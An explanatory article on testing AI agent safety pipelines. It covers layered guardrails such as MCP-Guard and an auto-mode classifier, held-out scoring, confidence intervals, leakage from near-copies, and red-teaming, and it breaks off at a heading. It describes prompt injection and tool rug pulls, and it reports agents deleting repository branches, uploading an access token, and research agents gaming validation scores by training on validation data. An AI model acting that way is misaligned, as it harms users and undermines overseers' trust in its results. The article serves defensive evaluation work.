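# Testing an AI agent safety pipeline with held-out data and red-teaming

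## The pipeline, its training corpus and the two usual tests

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that uses tools to do things like send email, run code and edit files. It repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call until the task is finished or someone stops it. The full record of a run, including requests, tool calls, tool results and replies, is called a trajectory. Because an agent's errors affect real files and accounts, developers add a safety pipeline, which is a set of checks, called layers, on the agent's inputs, actions and outputs. Before release, they usually test the pipeline by scoring it on labelled examples kept out of its training and by red-teaming it, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make it fail.

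### What can go wrong in a run

The trouble may start with a user who asks for something harmful outright or tries a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer forbids. It may also start with a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or email that the agent will read, hoping to redirect the agent. Sometimes the agent makes a mistake without being attacked.

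Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of agents taking harmful actions without being prompted to. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and auto mode is a pipeline that approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's incident log, one agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes both incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent understood the goal but went further than the user would have approved. It distinguishes this from honest mistakes, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy, and also considers the possibility of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

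These cases differ a good deal for a detector. A prompt injection leaves hostile text in the trajectory, which a model can learn to recognise. But suppose a user writes "cancel my job", and the agent searches the cluster, picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. The job could be a colleague's. That trajectory contains no hostile text, and only the proposed action is wrong.

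### Where the layers sit

Developers therefore place checks at several points. Microsoft's guardrail system for agents can check the user's input, the agent's proposed tool calls, the content that tools return, and the final reply. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, divides these checks into input guardrails, which cover user input, retrieved tool results and the agent's stored memory, and output guardrails, which cover replies and tool calls. Output guardrails take more time and computing because they have to wait for the model and then process more data. But checking a proposed tool call has the advantage that the agent has chosen a specific action and hasn't yet carried it out.

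At that point, a pipeline usually uses a guard model, which is trained to label a prompt, action or trajectory as safe or unsafe. For example, the guard models in *ToolSafe* (2026) rate the safety of the agent's planned action, given the interaction so far and the descriptions of the available tools.

In auto mode, one layer scans what tools return and adds a warning for the agent if the content looks like a prompt injection. A separate classifier decides whether to allow actions. Anthropic deliberately withholds tool results and the agent's own prose from this classifier, so that injected text cannot reach it and the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. As a result, the classifier cannot tell whether a job number came from a real query or the agent made it up.

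A simpler alternative is to ask the user, which Claude Code does by default, but users accept 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a controlled experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers may have been careless because they were working in an environment built for the study and not on their own code, but the gap is very wide.

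A single checkpoint would not be enough, however well it worked. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "rug pull", in which a tool behaves well until a registry has approved it and later turns malicious while running. The registry has access only to the tool's description and declared interface, so no improvement to its check would catch the attack, and another layer has to monitor the tool at run time.

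### MCP-Guard, a pipeline of three layers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets agents find and call tools run by other parties. Each tool has a natural-language description that goes straight into the agent's context, so a malicious provider can plant instructions there before anyone uses the tool. *MCP-Guard* (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against this and related attacks. It sits between the agent and the tool servers and inspects the traffic between them.

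The pipeline first checks each request against fixed text patterns for overt threats, such as database commands where they don't belong or paths to sensitive files. This takes under two milliseconds, and a match blocks the request immediately. The remaining requests go to a detector, an existing text model called E5 that Xing and colleagues trained further on attack and benign examples. It outputs a probability that the request is malicious, in about 55 milliseconds. If that probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, a language model acts as judge. The judge receives the raw request without the detector's score, so that it cannot simply defer to the detector, and answers "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain". If the answer is "uncertain", the pipeline blocks the request when the detector's probability is above a threshold, and the paper gives 0.45 as an example. Every request that reaches the judge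 has a probability above 0.45, so at that setting "uncertain" always leads to a block.

### How developers make a corpus

The detector in such a pipeline learns from a corpus of examples labeled safe or unsafe. Few developers have thousands of recorded attacks on their own agent, so they assemble the corpus from several sources.

Public attack collections are the easiest source of attack examples to obtain. Xing and colleagues cite public lists of database and command injections, and they used GPT-4 to expand their material into a benchmark of 70,448 attacks, each rewritten to fit a valid MCP message. People reviewed a subset, and the team discarded about 15% as poor. Of the 70,448 attacks, 68,172 are jailbreak instructions and only 326 are prompt injections. The team used a smaller curated set of 2,153 attacks and 3,105 benign tool descriptions for its experiments.

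Public collections mostly hold single prompts or strings, but an agent's guard model needs whole trajectories, so a language model writes them. *RePolicy* (2026) samples a combination of tools and an environment, and has a model invent the user's request, the agent's actions and the tool results. Filters then remove near-duplicates and trajectories with impossible tool use or labels that the content does not support. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) adds a planning step that fixes the risk and the outcome before a model writes the trajectory to match. One scenario can yield an unsafe version, in which the agent fails to avoid the risk, and a safe one, in which it refuses, checks or warns. These pairs are useful for training because a guard model cannot tell the two versions apart by topic. But the label on a planned trajectory comes from the plan, so it is correct only if the model that wrote the text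 followed the plan.

The safe half also needs examples of ordinary work so that the guard model learns what normal looks like. *AgentRedBench* (2026) trained its guard on 3,070 benign examples and 660 attacks written by two language models. A company with users can easily collect real benign traffic; Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 actual tool calls by its own employees. Real unsafe actions are much scarcer. Anthropic had 52, because each one required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice and label it. This scarcity is the main reason the unsafe half of a corpus tends to be synthetic.

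### Training and the held-out split

Training adjusts the detector until its outputs agree with the labels. For MCP-Guard's detector the quantity to minimise is the standard one for two-way classification:

$$L = \frac{-(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_N)}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability that the detector gives to the correct label of example $i$. This is its malicious probability if the example is an attack, and one minus that if it is benign. Confident errors increase the loss the most. An attack that the detector rates at 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the sum before averaging, while one that it rates at 0.99 adds about 0.01.

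A large enough model can drive this quantity down by memorising the examples, so a good score on them proves little. The usual remedy is a random split, in which the developer shuffles the corpus, trains on 90% of it and tests on the remaining 10%, called the held-out split. The detector has not seen these cases, but they are in-distribution, meaning that the same process produced both them and the training data. Xing and colleagues used an 80/20 split, stratified so that attacks and benign items appear in the same proportion in both parts.

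Two error rates describe the result. The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that a layer or pipeline lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it blocks or flags. Many papers report recall and precision instead. Recall is the share of unsafe cases caught, or 100% minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of blocked or flagged cases that are unsafe. Unlike the two error rates, it depends on the proportion of unsafe cases in the test.

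MCP-Guard's pattern matching has a precision of 97.67% and a recall of 38.89%. When it blocks something it is nearly always right, and it misses three attacks in five. Nobody would deploy it alone. The published percentages for the various combinations of layers correspond to these counts:

| Layers in use | Attacks caught, of 432 | Miss rate | Benign items blocked, of 621 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
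| Pattern matching | 168 | 61.1% | 4 | 0.6% |
| Trained detector | 404 | 6.5% | 14 | 2.3% |
| Pattern matching and detector | 406 | 6.0% | 17 | 2.7% |
| All three, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 430 | 0.5% | 40 | 6.4% |

The lopsided score of the pattern matching was a choice. With their initial keywords Xing and colleagues had few misses and many false alarms, and they tightened the patterns because a block at this stage is final while a missed attack still has to get past the detector. (They do not state on which data they did the tightening. If it was the held-out fifth, the score flatters the patterns a little.)

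The table also shows that adding pattern matching to the detector catches only two more of the 432 attacks, so the detector alone would have caught almost everything the patterns catch. The patterns mainly save a little time, cutting the average per request from 55 to 49 milliseconds. The judge reduces misses much more, catching another 24 attacks, but it also raises 23 more false alarms.

How well that trade-off works depends on the model used as the judge. With Llama 2 13B, an older open model, the whole pipeline blocks about 259 of the 621 benign items. This is hard to reconcile with the design as described, in which the judge sees only a narrow band of doubtful cases. The first two layers together wrongly block 17 benign items, so about 240 others must have reached the judge. Either the doubtful band held more than a third of the benign items, or the judge saw far more traffic than the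 design provides for.

Anthropic's auto mode uses the opposite arrangement. Its action classifier starts with a fast filter that is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Only the actions it flags go on to a slower, more careful reasoning step, which can overrule the filter. Adding this step lowers the false alarm rate on real traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raises the miss rate on the 52 real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. Later layers can therefore correct misses in MCP-Guard and false alarms in auto mode, so a layer's own score is hard to interpret without knowing which arrangement it belongs to.

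### Red-teaming

Xing and colleagues report no red-teaming of MCP-Guard, though other developers routinely red-team their systems. Red-teamers may be employees, outside specialists or programs, including other language models. They look for an input that gets a harmful action through, and if one fails, they try another. Anthropic tested auto mode with internal red-teaming and third-party penetration testing, in which testers are commissioned to try to break into a system.

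Red-teaming produces a collection of attacks that worked, often with an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate means little unless it is reported with its unit and the number of tries, since an attacker with a hundred tries at a task will succeed more often than one with a single try. Neither this rate nor a miss rate on held-out data can replace the other, because the two tests measure different things.

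### A worked example

The example here is an invented pipeline, kept simpler than any real one so that the reasoning is easier to follow. It has three layers: fixed rules, a guard model and a language model as judge. Its developers have a corpus of 20,000 labelled trajectories, half of them unsafe, from public attack sets, synthetic trajectories and benign traffic. They hold out a random tenth (1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe cases) and train on the other 18,000.

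On the held-out tenth, the pipeline misses 10 of the unsafe cases and blocks 10 of the safe ones, so its miss rate and false alarm rate are both 1%. The developers then do some red-teaming, fix the failures it finds, and prepare to release the agent. They would like to conclude from the 10 misses that the agent is safe in use, or at least that only about one attack in a hundred will get through.

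## What a score on a held-out tenth of the corpus estimates

The invented pipeline let 10 of 1,000 unsafe test cases through. On its own, that count describes only those old cases, which attackers may never send again. The developers care about future cases, and the count supports an estimate for some of them, but it is easy to misjudge which ones.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two meanings of a percentage score. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on a test's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Developers who quote a held-out score nearly always mean generalized accuracy, so what they are claiming depends on which questions count as similar.

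If the held-out tenth is chosen at random, the miss rate on it estimates the probability $m$ that the pipeline would miss a new unsafe case made by the same procedure as the corpus. That means the same public attack sets, the same models writing trajectories and the same filters. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes this kind of generalization as "doing well on more data from the same source", and warns that it does not extend to other sources.

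### Why the estimate is unbiased

Let $X_i$ be 1 if the pipeline misses test case $i$ and 0 if it catches it. The held-out miss rate is the average of these values, and its expected value is

$$E[\hat m] = \frac{E[X_1] + E[X_2] + \dots + E[X_n]}{n} = \frac{n\,m}{n} = m$$

Each $E[X_i]$ equals $m$ because the pipeline was built without the held-out cases, so each one is equivalent to a new draw from the process. The shuffle gives every case the same chance of landing in the test part, so the held-out tenth is on average as hard as the rest. The score is therefore an unbiased estimate, meaning that its errors would average to zero over many repetitions.

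A single score can still be well off. Another thousand cases from the same process might have produced 7 misses or 14.

### How far off ten misses can be

Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repetitions. For 10 misses in 1,000, the exact version, named after Clopper and Pearson, runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the true rate were at the lower end, 10 or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, 10 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The true rate could therefore be nearly twice the score.

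Many evaluations use a simpler formula, the score plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\hat m(1-\hat m)/n}$. Here it gives 0.4% to 1.6%, which is too low at both ends. With no misses it gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the pipeline is certain to catch everything. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 cases, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer cases they contained it less often. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an approximation that is usually a little narrower than the exact interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that Wilson intervals did well on yes-or-no data.

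For ten misses in 1,000, the Wilson and exact intervals are the same when rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, so the choice between them hardly matters. The size of the test matters much more. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real overeager actions, so its Wilson interval is wide, at roughly 9% to 30%.

What if the pipeline had missed nothing? If its true miss rate is $m$, it catches all of $n$ independent cases with probability $(1-m)^n$. To find the largest $m$ that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this probability to 5%:

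$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-m)$ is close to $-m$ when $m$ is small. Even with no misses in 1,000 cases, the true miss rate could therefore be about 0.3%. This "rule of three" is routine in drug safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a side effect may exist even if it never appeared in a trial.

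The rule also applies to subgroups. A random tenth of MCP-Guard's full benchmark would hold only about 33 prompt injections, and a detector that caught all 33 could still miss 9% of such attacks.

All these calculations treat each test case as independent evidence. If some cases are rewrites of one another, the real uncertainty is larger.

Collecting more cases narrows the interval. With 100 misses in 10,000 cases, it runs from 0.8% to 1.2%, and with 1,000 in 100,000, from 0.94% to 1.06%. But the larger sample only estimates the same $m$ more precisely. If the process that made the corpus never produces an attack in Finnish, a test set of a million cases from that process won't contain one.

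### What the split is good for

Within those limits, the held-out split is very useful. It shows when a guard model has merely memorised its training examples. It also catches regressions, such as when a new prompt stops the judge from detecting attacks it used to catch. Finally, it measures performance on known attacks. Attackers can copy these with almost no effort, so a pipeline that fails on them needs fixing, and red-teaming is hardly necessary to show that.

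The held-out tenth is particularly good for comparing versions, because both can be tested on the same cases. Suppose a new version misses 16 of the 1,000 unsafe cases where the old one missed 10. If these results came from two separate samples, the difference would be within the noise. But suppose the new version misses the same 10 and six more, so all six disagreements go against it. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) mentions this advantage of paired comparisons.

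Small differences still need a significance test. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, re-analysed a public ranking of models. A third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### How tuning wears out a test set

The estimate is unbiased only if the developers built the pipeline without using the test cases, and this condition is easy to break. Suppose they try 20 prompts for the judge, score each on the held-out tenth and keep the best. If all 20 versions have a true miss rate of 1% and err independently, the best-scoring one will typically miss about five cases. The developers will then report a miss rate of 0.5%, although the true rate is still 1%.

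The test score can be further from the true score when developers use earlier scores to build the next version. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives an extreme example in which developers generate $k$ classifiers that label cases at random, keep those that happen to beat chance on a test set of $n$ cases, and combine them by majority vote. The combined classifier still has a true error rate of 50%, but its test score beats chance by a margin that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. For $k$ classifiers chosen in advance, the largest gap between test score and true score grows only like $\sqrt{(\log k)/n}$. With 100 classifiers and 1,000 cases, the two values are about 0.32 and 0.07, ignoring constants.

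Reusing a held-out set has caused less overfitting in practice than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, in which entrants repeatedly saw their scores on one held-out set and a second set decided the final ranking. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Researchers have also followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the models that did better on the old set generally did better on the new one too, so years of tuning had produced real progress. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* offers a partial explanation. Successive models make many of the same mistakes, so trying one more adds less chance of a lucky high score than the theory allows.

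How much the developer sees also matters. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had AI research agents tune models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds, using a validation set (data for choosing between versions). The agents saw only scores, and their validation results stayed close to their results on a separate holdout. The team then gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. The set-up was deliberately extreme, with smaller validation sets or corrupted labels in several tasks.

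A safety team is closer to the extreme case than it may seem, because developers naturally read the misses. Suppose they read the ten missed trajectories, write a rule to catch each one and run the test again. They now have no misses in 1,000. They can't use the rule of three, which would suggest a miss rate below 0.3%, because they wrote their rules for those cases, and the true rate may have barely changed.

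Safety teams can also tolerate less error in their estimates. Bertran and colleagues observed gaps of up to 1.9 percentage points between validation and holdout accuracy, even when agents learned only whether each model had improved on the best so far. Part of that gap is sampling noise. An error of that size hardly matters for an image classifier, but it is too large for a pipeline that is supposed to miss 1% of attacks.

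The standard precaution is to tune on a validation set and leave the test set alone until the end. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), which presents a detector of abnormal agent behaviour, set aside 5,822 trajectories for the final test before any training began. It used another 5,752 for training and 1,015 for tuning. Once a test set has influenced the design, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends demoting it to a validation set and using a new test set. A stricter option is to withhold the test data from developers, as NIST does in an evaluation programme it announced in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

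### From the score to safety in use

Even a perfectly protected test set yields only $m$. To get from "few misses on held-out data" to "safe in use", the developers need five premises:

1. *The test cases are independent of the training cases.* If they overlap, the pipeline partly remembers the answers, and the score is too good even for known attacks.
2. *Future attacks come from the process that made the corpus.* If they don't, $m$ is the miss rate for the wrong set of attacks.
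3. *Attackers do not react to the defence.* If they do, they can look for the 1% that gets through and send only that.
4. *The score describes the whole system.* If it belongs to one layer, or to a test version without the real tools, the released system may miss more or fewer attacks.
5. *The labels and thresholds match those in use.* If they don't, the test counts the wrong events as misses, or measures a setting at which nobody runs the pipeline.

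Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences. The data at least partly failed to represent the real problem in 90% of them, and information that would be unavailable in practice had leaked into training in 73%. More than half used an unsuitable model of the attacker, and more than half tested their systems only in the laboratory. A random split can itself cause leakage because it ignores dates, so a detector can train on this year's attacks and then be tested on last year's.

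Language models make it even harder to keep the test data independent of the training data. A guard model is usually built from a model already trained on much of the internet, possibly including the public attack sets in the corpus, and shuffling the corpus can't undo that. In a case study in *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025), leaking 20% of the test data into training raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11.

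The premise about future attacks looks doubtful even without an adversary. Accuracy dropped on a rebuilt ImageNet test set even though the researchers who rebuilt it were trying to reproduce the original process, and attackers have no reason to make their attacks resemble the corpus.

### How much new attacks can change the answer

Suppose a share $w$ of the attacks in use comes from outside the process that made the corpus, and the pipeline misses a share $m_{\text{new}}$ of those. If the remaining attacks resemble the corpus, the miss rate in use is

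$$\text{risk} = (1-w)\,m_{\text{known}} + w\,m_{\text{new}}$$

Take $m_{\text{known}}$ as the measured 1%, and assume that 10% of attacks are new and that the pipeline misses 40% of them. The risk is then 0.9% + 4% = 4.9%, or about one attack in twenty where the developers hoped for one in a hundred. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Share of attacks that are new ($w$) | $m_{\text{new}}$ = 0.2% | $m_{\text{new}}$ = 10% | $m_{\text{new}}$ = 40% | $m_{\text{new}}$ = 80% |
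|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 20.5% | 40.5% |

The left-hand column shows that the score can also overstate the risk. This could happen if the developers filled the corpus with difficult synthetic cases and real attackers were cruder. But the score can overstate the risk by at most one percentage point, while it can understate it by dozens.

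Improving the score doesn't help much either. In the 4.9% case, a pipeline that caught every known attack would still miss 4% of all attacks. A larger test set would only estimate $m_{\text{known}}$ more precisely within the range 0.5% to 1.8%, which corresponds to a total miss rate of about 4.4% to 5.6%.

Every entry in the table is compatible with the same ten misses, because the split contains no information about $w$ or $m_{\text{new}}$. Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, analyze the case where a safe deployment and a harmful one produce identical evidence before release. Any rule that uses only this evidence must have the same probabilities of releasing the system ($p$), holding it back ($q$), and abstaining ($r$) for both deployments. Its error probability is $p$ for the harmful deployment and $q$ for the safe one. Since $p + q = 1 - r$, at least one of these is $(1-r)/2$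 or more. A rule that abstains 20% of the time will therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time for one of the two deployments.

Behera and Payal acknowledge that the argument is standard. They constructed their 272 matched pairs of deployments to fit it, so the pairs don't show how often real deployments are this ambiguous. They also tested monitoring outcomes after an update as a remedy. With 20,000 attempted observations per simulated run, their monitor met their criterion for correct decisions in every safe and every harmful deployment. In a separate test of 18 combinations of conditions, however, it became reliable with the same number of attempted observations in only four. It needed more data when the harmful and safe rates were close, the affected group was rare, or some outcomes were missing. New attacks on an agent are likely to be rare at first, and successful ones may go unnoticed,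 so monitoring will be slowest to reveal $m_{\text{new}}$ early on, when developers most need to know it.

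## How near-copies and shared sources inflate held-out scores

Held-out testing assumes that the test cases are independent of the training cases. Randomly shuffling the cases before splitting them does not guarantee this. If a corpus contains two nearly identical trajectories, the guard model may train on one and be tested on the other.

The held-out score is still accurate for future attacks that repeat examples in the corpus as often as those examples repeat each other. Few real attacks will repeat them that often, so the score can be too high even for new attacks of a familiar kind.

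The overlap in a corpus may come from copies of the same text, many cases built from one template or scenario, or datasets with distinctive styles that reveal the label. A text search finds copies, but templates and styles are harder to detect.

### Copies on both sides of the split

When a held-out case has one copy elsewhere in the corpus, that copy is in the training set 90% of the time. With two copies, at least one is there 99% of the time. The guard model can then classify the case correctly by reproducing the copy's label from training.

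How much near-copies inflate a score depends on the model. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) studied models that sort purchases into categories. Keeping identical items on the same side of the split took 0.8 to 8.6 points off the scores of models that learn from an item's words. On one dataset, a method that looks up the most similar training example lost 8.6 points, while a fine-tuned language model lost 3.4, so there is no standard amount to subtract from a published score.

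An overall score such as F1 can also hide this inflation. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) split recorded network traffic both at random and by recording session. With one set of features, attack recall was about 80% under the session split and 94% under the random split, so the apparent miss rate fell from 20% to 6%. F1 hardly changed because precision was lower under the random split.

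*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) describes a small text classifier trained on synthetic prompts to detect prompt injection. The classifier scored 100% on a randomly held-out tenth of the prompts, but 70.1% of those had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. It scored 75.5% on a separate test in which most attacks belonged to three types excluded from training.

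A follow-up experiment suggests that the copies do not explain the whole difference. Akhi added 24 examples of the two main missing attack types to the training data. The classifier then scored 97.6% on a test whose attacks shared no template parts with those 24 examples, and 97.2% on one whose attacks did. Repeated templates made no difference in that experiment, and the earlier problem was that the classifier had no training examples of those attack types.

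### Many cases from one template

Template-built cases are common because they are easy to make. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) describes a test set in which a script inserts requests into 65 injection texts from three public benchmarks. Each of the 1,800 pairs of requests goes into ten of these texts, so thousands of cases share the same 65 texts.

Test cases that share a template can inflate confidence in a score even if the template is absent from training. A pipeline that catches one case from a template will probably catch the others, so each additional case adds little evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect (DEFF). It depends on the number of cases per template, $k$, and the correlation between results within a template, $\rho$. A $\rho$ of 0 means that results from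 the same template are no more alike than results from different templates, and a $\rho$ of 1 means that the pipeline catches either all of a template's cases or none of them.

Suppose that 1,000 unsafe test cases come from 50 templates, 20 from each, and assume a correlation of 0.5. Then

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (k-1)\rho = 1 + 19 \times 0.5 = 10.5, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1000}{10.5} \approx 95$$

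The test carries about as much information as 95 independent cases. If the pipeline misses none of the 1,000 cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/95, or 3%, on its true miss rate. If all 1,000 cases were independent, the bound would be 0.3%.

Kaur warns that this substitution is only a first approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With a correlation of 0.5 and an average miss rate $m$, the probability of no misses in all 50 templates is

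$$\left[\left(1-\frac{m}{1}\right)\left(1-\frac{m}{2}\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{m}{20}\right)\right]^{50} \approx e^{-180m}$$

Setting this to 5% gives $m \approx 1.7\%$. If the correlation were 1, the test would amount to 50 independent cases and the limit would be about 6%. The exact limit depends on the assumed correlation and model, but both figures are several times the naive 0.3%.

The invented pipeline's ten misses also give a less precise estimate of its miss rate. With an effective sample of 95, the Wilson interval around 1% runs from roughly 0.2% to 5.6%, compared with 0.5% to 1.8% for independent cases. How the misses are spread across templates matters too. Ten misses in ten different templates suggest scattered errors, but if all ten come from one template, half of that template's 20 cases get through, and an attacker who happens to use it will succeed far more than 1% of the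 time.

Once the pipeline misses some cases, developers can use the results to estimate the correlation between cases in the same group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which widen the interval according to how strongly those cases tend to succeed or fail together. After a perfect score, this method doesn't help because it gives an interval of zero width, as the simple formula does.

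Repeated runs of one prompt also form a cluster. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 held-out prompts and reported that four prompts produced at least one harmful response. Readers can use this to estimate the rate per prompt but not per response, because Anthropic did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

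Near-copies sometimes have little effect on results. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, tested a layered gateway for agents' tool calls on 25,000 prompts, which formed 21,807 groups of near-copies. When they repeated their comparisons between gateway versions at the group level, every conclusion held except one, whose p-value rose from 0.018 to 0.09. However, their own generator had produced about four-fifths of the corpus, and they grouped prompts by surface text, so prompts with a common design but different wording would have counted as separate groups.

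Correcting the interval does not fix overlap with the training data. If a random split puts all 50 templates in both the training and held-out sets, the score only measures performance on new requests in templates already seen in training.

### Styles that give away the label

A corpus with no copies can still inflate held-out scores. Suppose the benign trajectories come from a company's logs and a language model wrote all the unsafe ones. If the two sources format dates differently, a guard model could tell them apart by date format alone. The held-out tenth contains the same difference, so the guard model would score very well on it even if it hadn't learned to recognize unsafe behavior.

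Akhi's classifier picked up a cue of this kind when it learned to treat encoded text as a sign of an attack. The 24 added examples included encoded attacks, but the training data had no harmless encoded prompts. After the addition, the classifier passed 9.3% of harmless prompts in unfamiliar encodings, down from 92.0%. The test with new templates could not reveal this problem because it also had no harmless encoded prompts.

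In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) looked for such effects in downloadable detectors. The training data for one of them, PIGuard, contained 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code with hidden instructions. At a threshold that flags 1% of the benign cases, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in tool results from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. The best detector caught 82.2% of the AgentDojo injections, so they are not impossible to detect.

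The same training data contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions in a third benchmark, InjecAgent, but only as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed all 62 in tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. Training on an attack's wording gave PIGuard no advantage when the surrounding format was new, so a search for shared attack strings can miss the overlap that most inflates scores.

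### Leaving out one dataset at a time

To measure how much a detector depends on its sources, developers can train it on all datasets but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this leave-one-dataset-out test to 18 public datasets, merging two similar ones to leave 17. The datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract secrets, and benign text.

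The detectors were probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations while it processes a prompt. Fomin reports their performance mainly as AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Probes on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, had an AUC of 0.997 on held-out test sets and 0.996 in cross-validation over five random splits. Leaving whole datasets out of training lowered the AUC to 0.912. The probes misranked about 3 in 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative example when the sources were familiar, and 88 in 1,000 when they were unfamiliar.

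AUC was lower in the leave-one-dataset-out test than in cross-validation by 8.4 points for this model, 8.0 for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. (The rounded AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9.) All four had scored between 0.996 and 0.999 in cross-validation, so no one could have predicted from those scores that the Qwen probes would do so much worse.

Six datasets came with official test sets, which allows a comparison for each one with the Llama probe:

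| Dataset | Content | Accuracy on its test set | Accuracy when left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and benign prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | Jailbreaks and benign prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Business emails, all benign | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Injections and benign prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
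| SafeGuard | Injections and benign prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Everything in Mosscap is malicious, so accuracy on it equals recall, and the miss rate rises from 0.5% to 20.6%. Enron contains only benign emails, and its false alarm rate rises from 0.8% to 17.4%.

Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can come to depend on its sources, labelling prompts from those datasets correctly just by recognising where they came from. The sources are easy to recognise. Fomin trained another classifier to identify a prompt's source using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler components. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets.

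Fomin also checked which features the attack detector relied on only because of a particular dataset. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 for Llama and 22 for Gemma lost more than half their weight when one of the datasets was left out. These counts depend on the cut-off, and other reasonable choices give anything from 7 to 28 for Llama.

Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap:

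| Remedy | Change in the leave-one-dataset-out result, in points |
|---|---|
| Remove the features identified as shortcuts (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Train the detector to hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Balance malicious and benign examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Give small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Give all datasets equal total weight | −1.0 |
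| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best reveal the dataset | −1.75 |

Deleting the directions that reveal the dataset improved the result on one set of injections by 21.4 points and worsened it on another by 34.4. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the directions that reveal the dataset must also carry information about attacks. Fomin did not tune exhaustively, and a better remedy may exist.

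### How much of the gap comes from dataset cues

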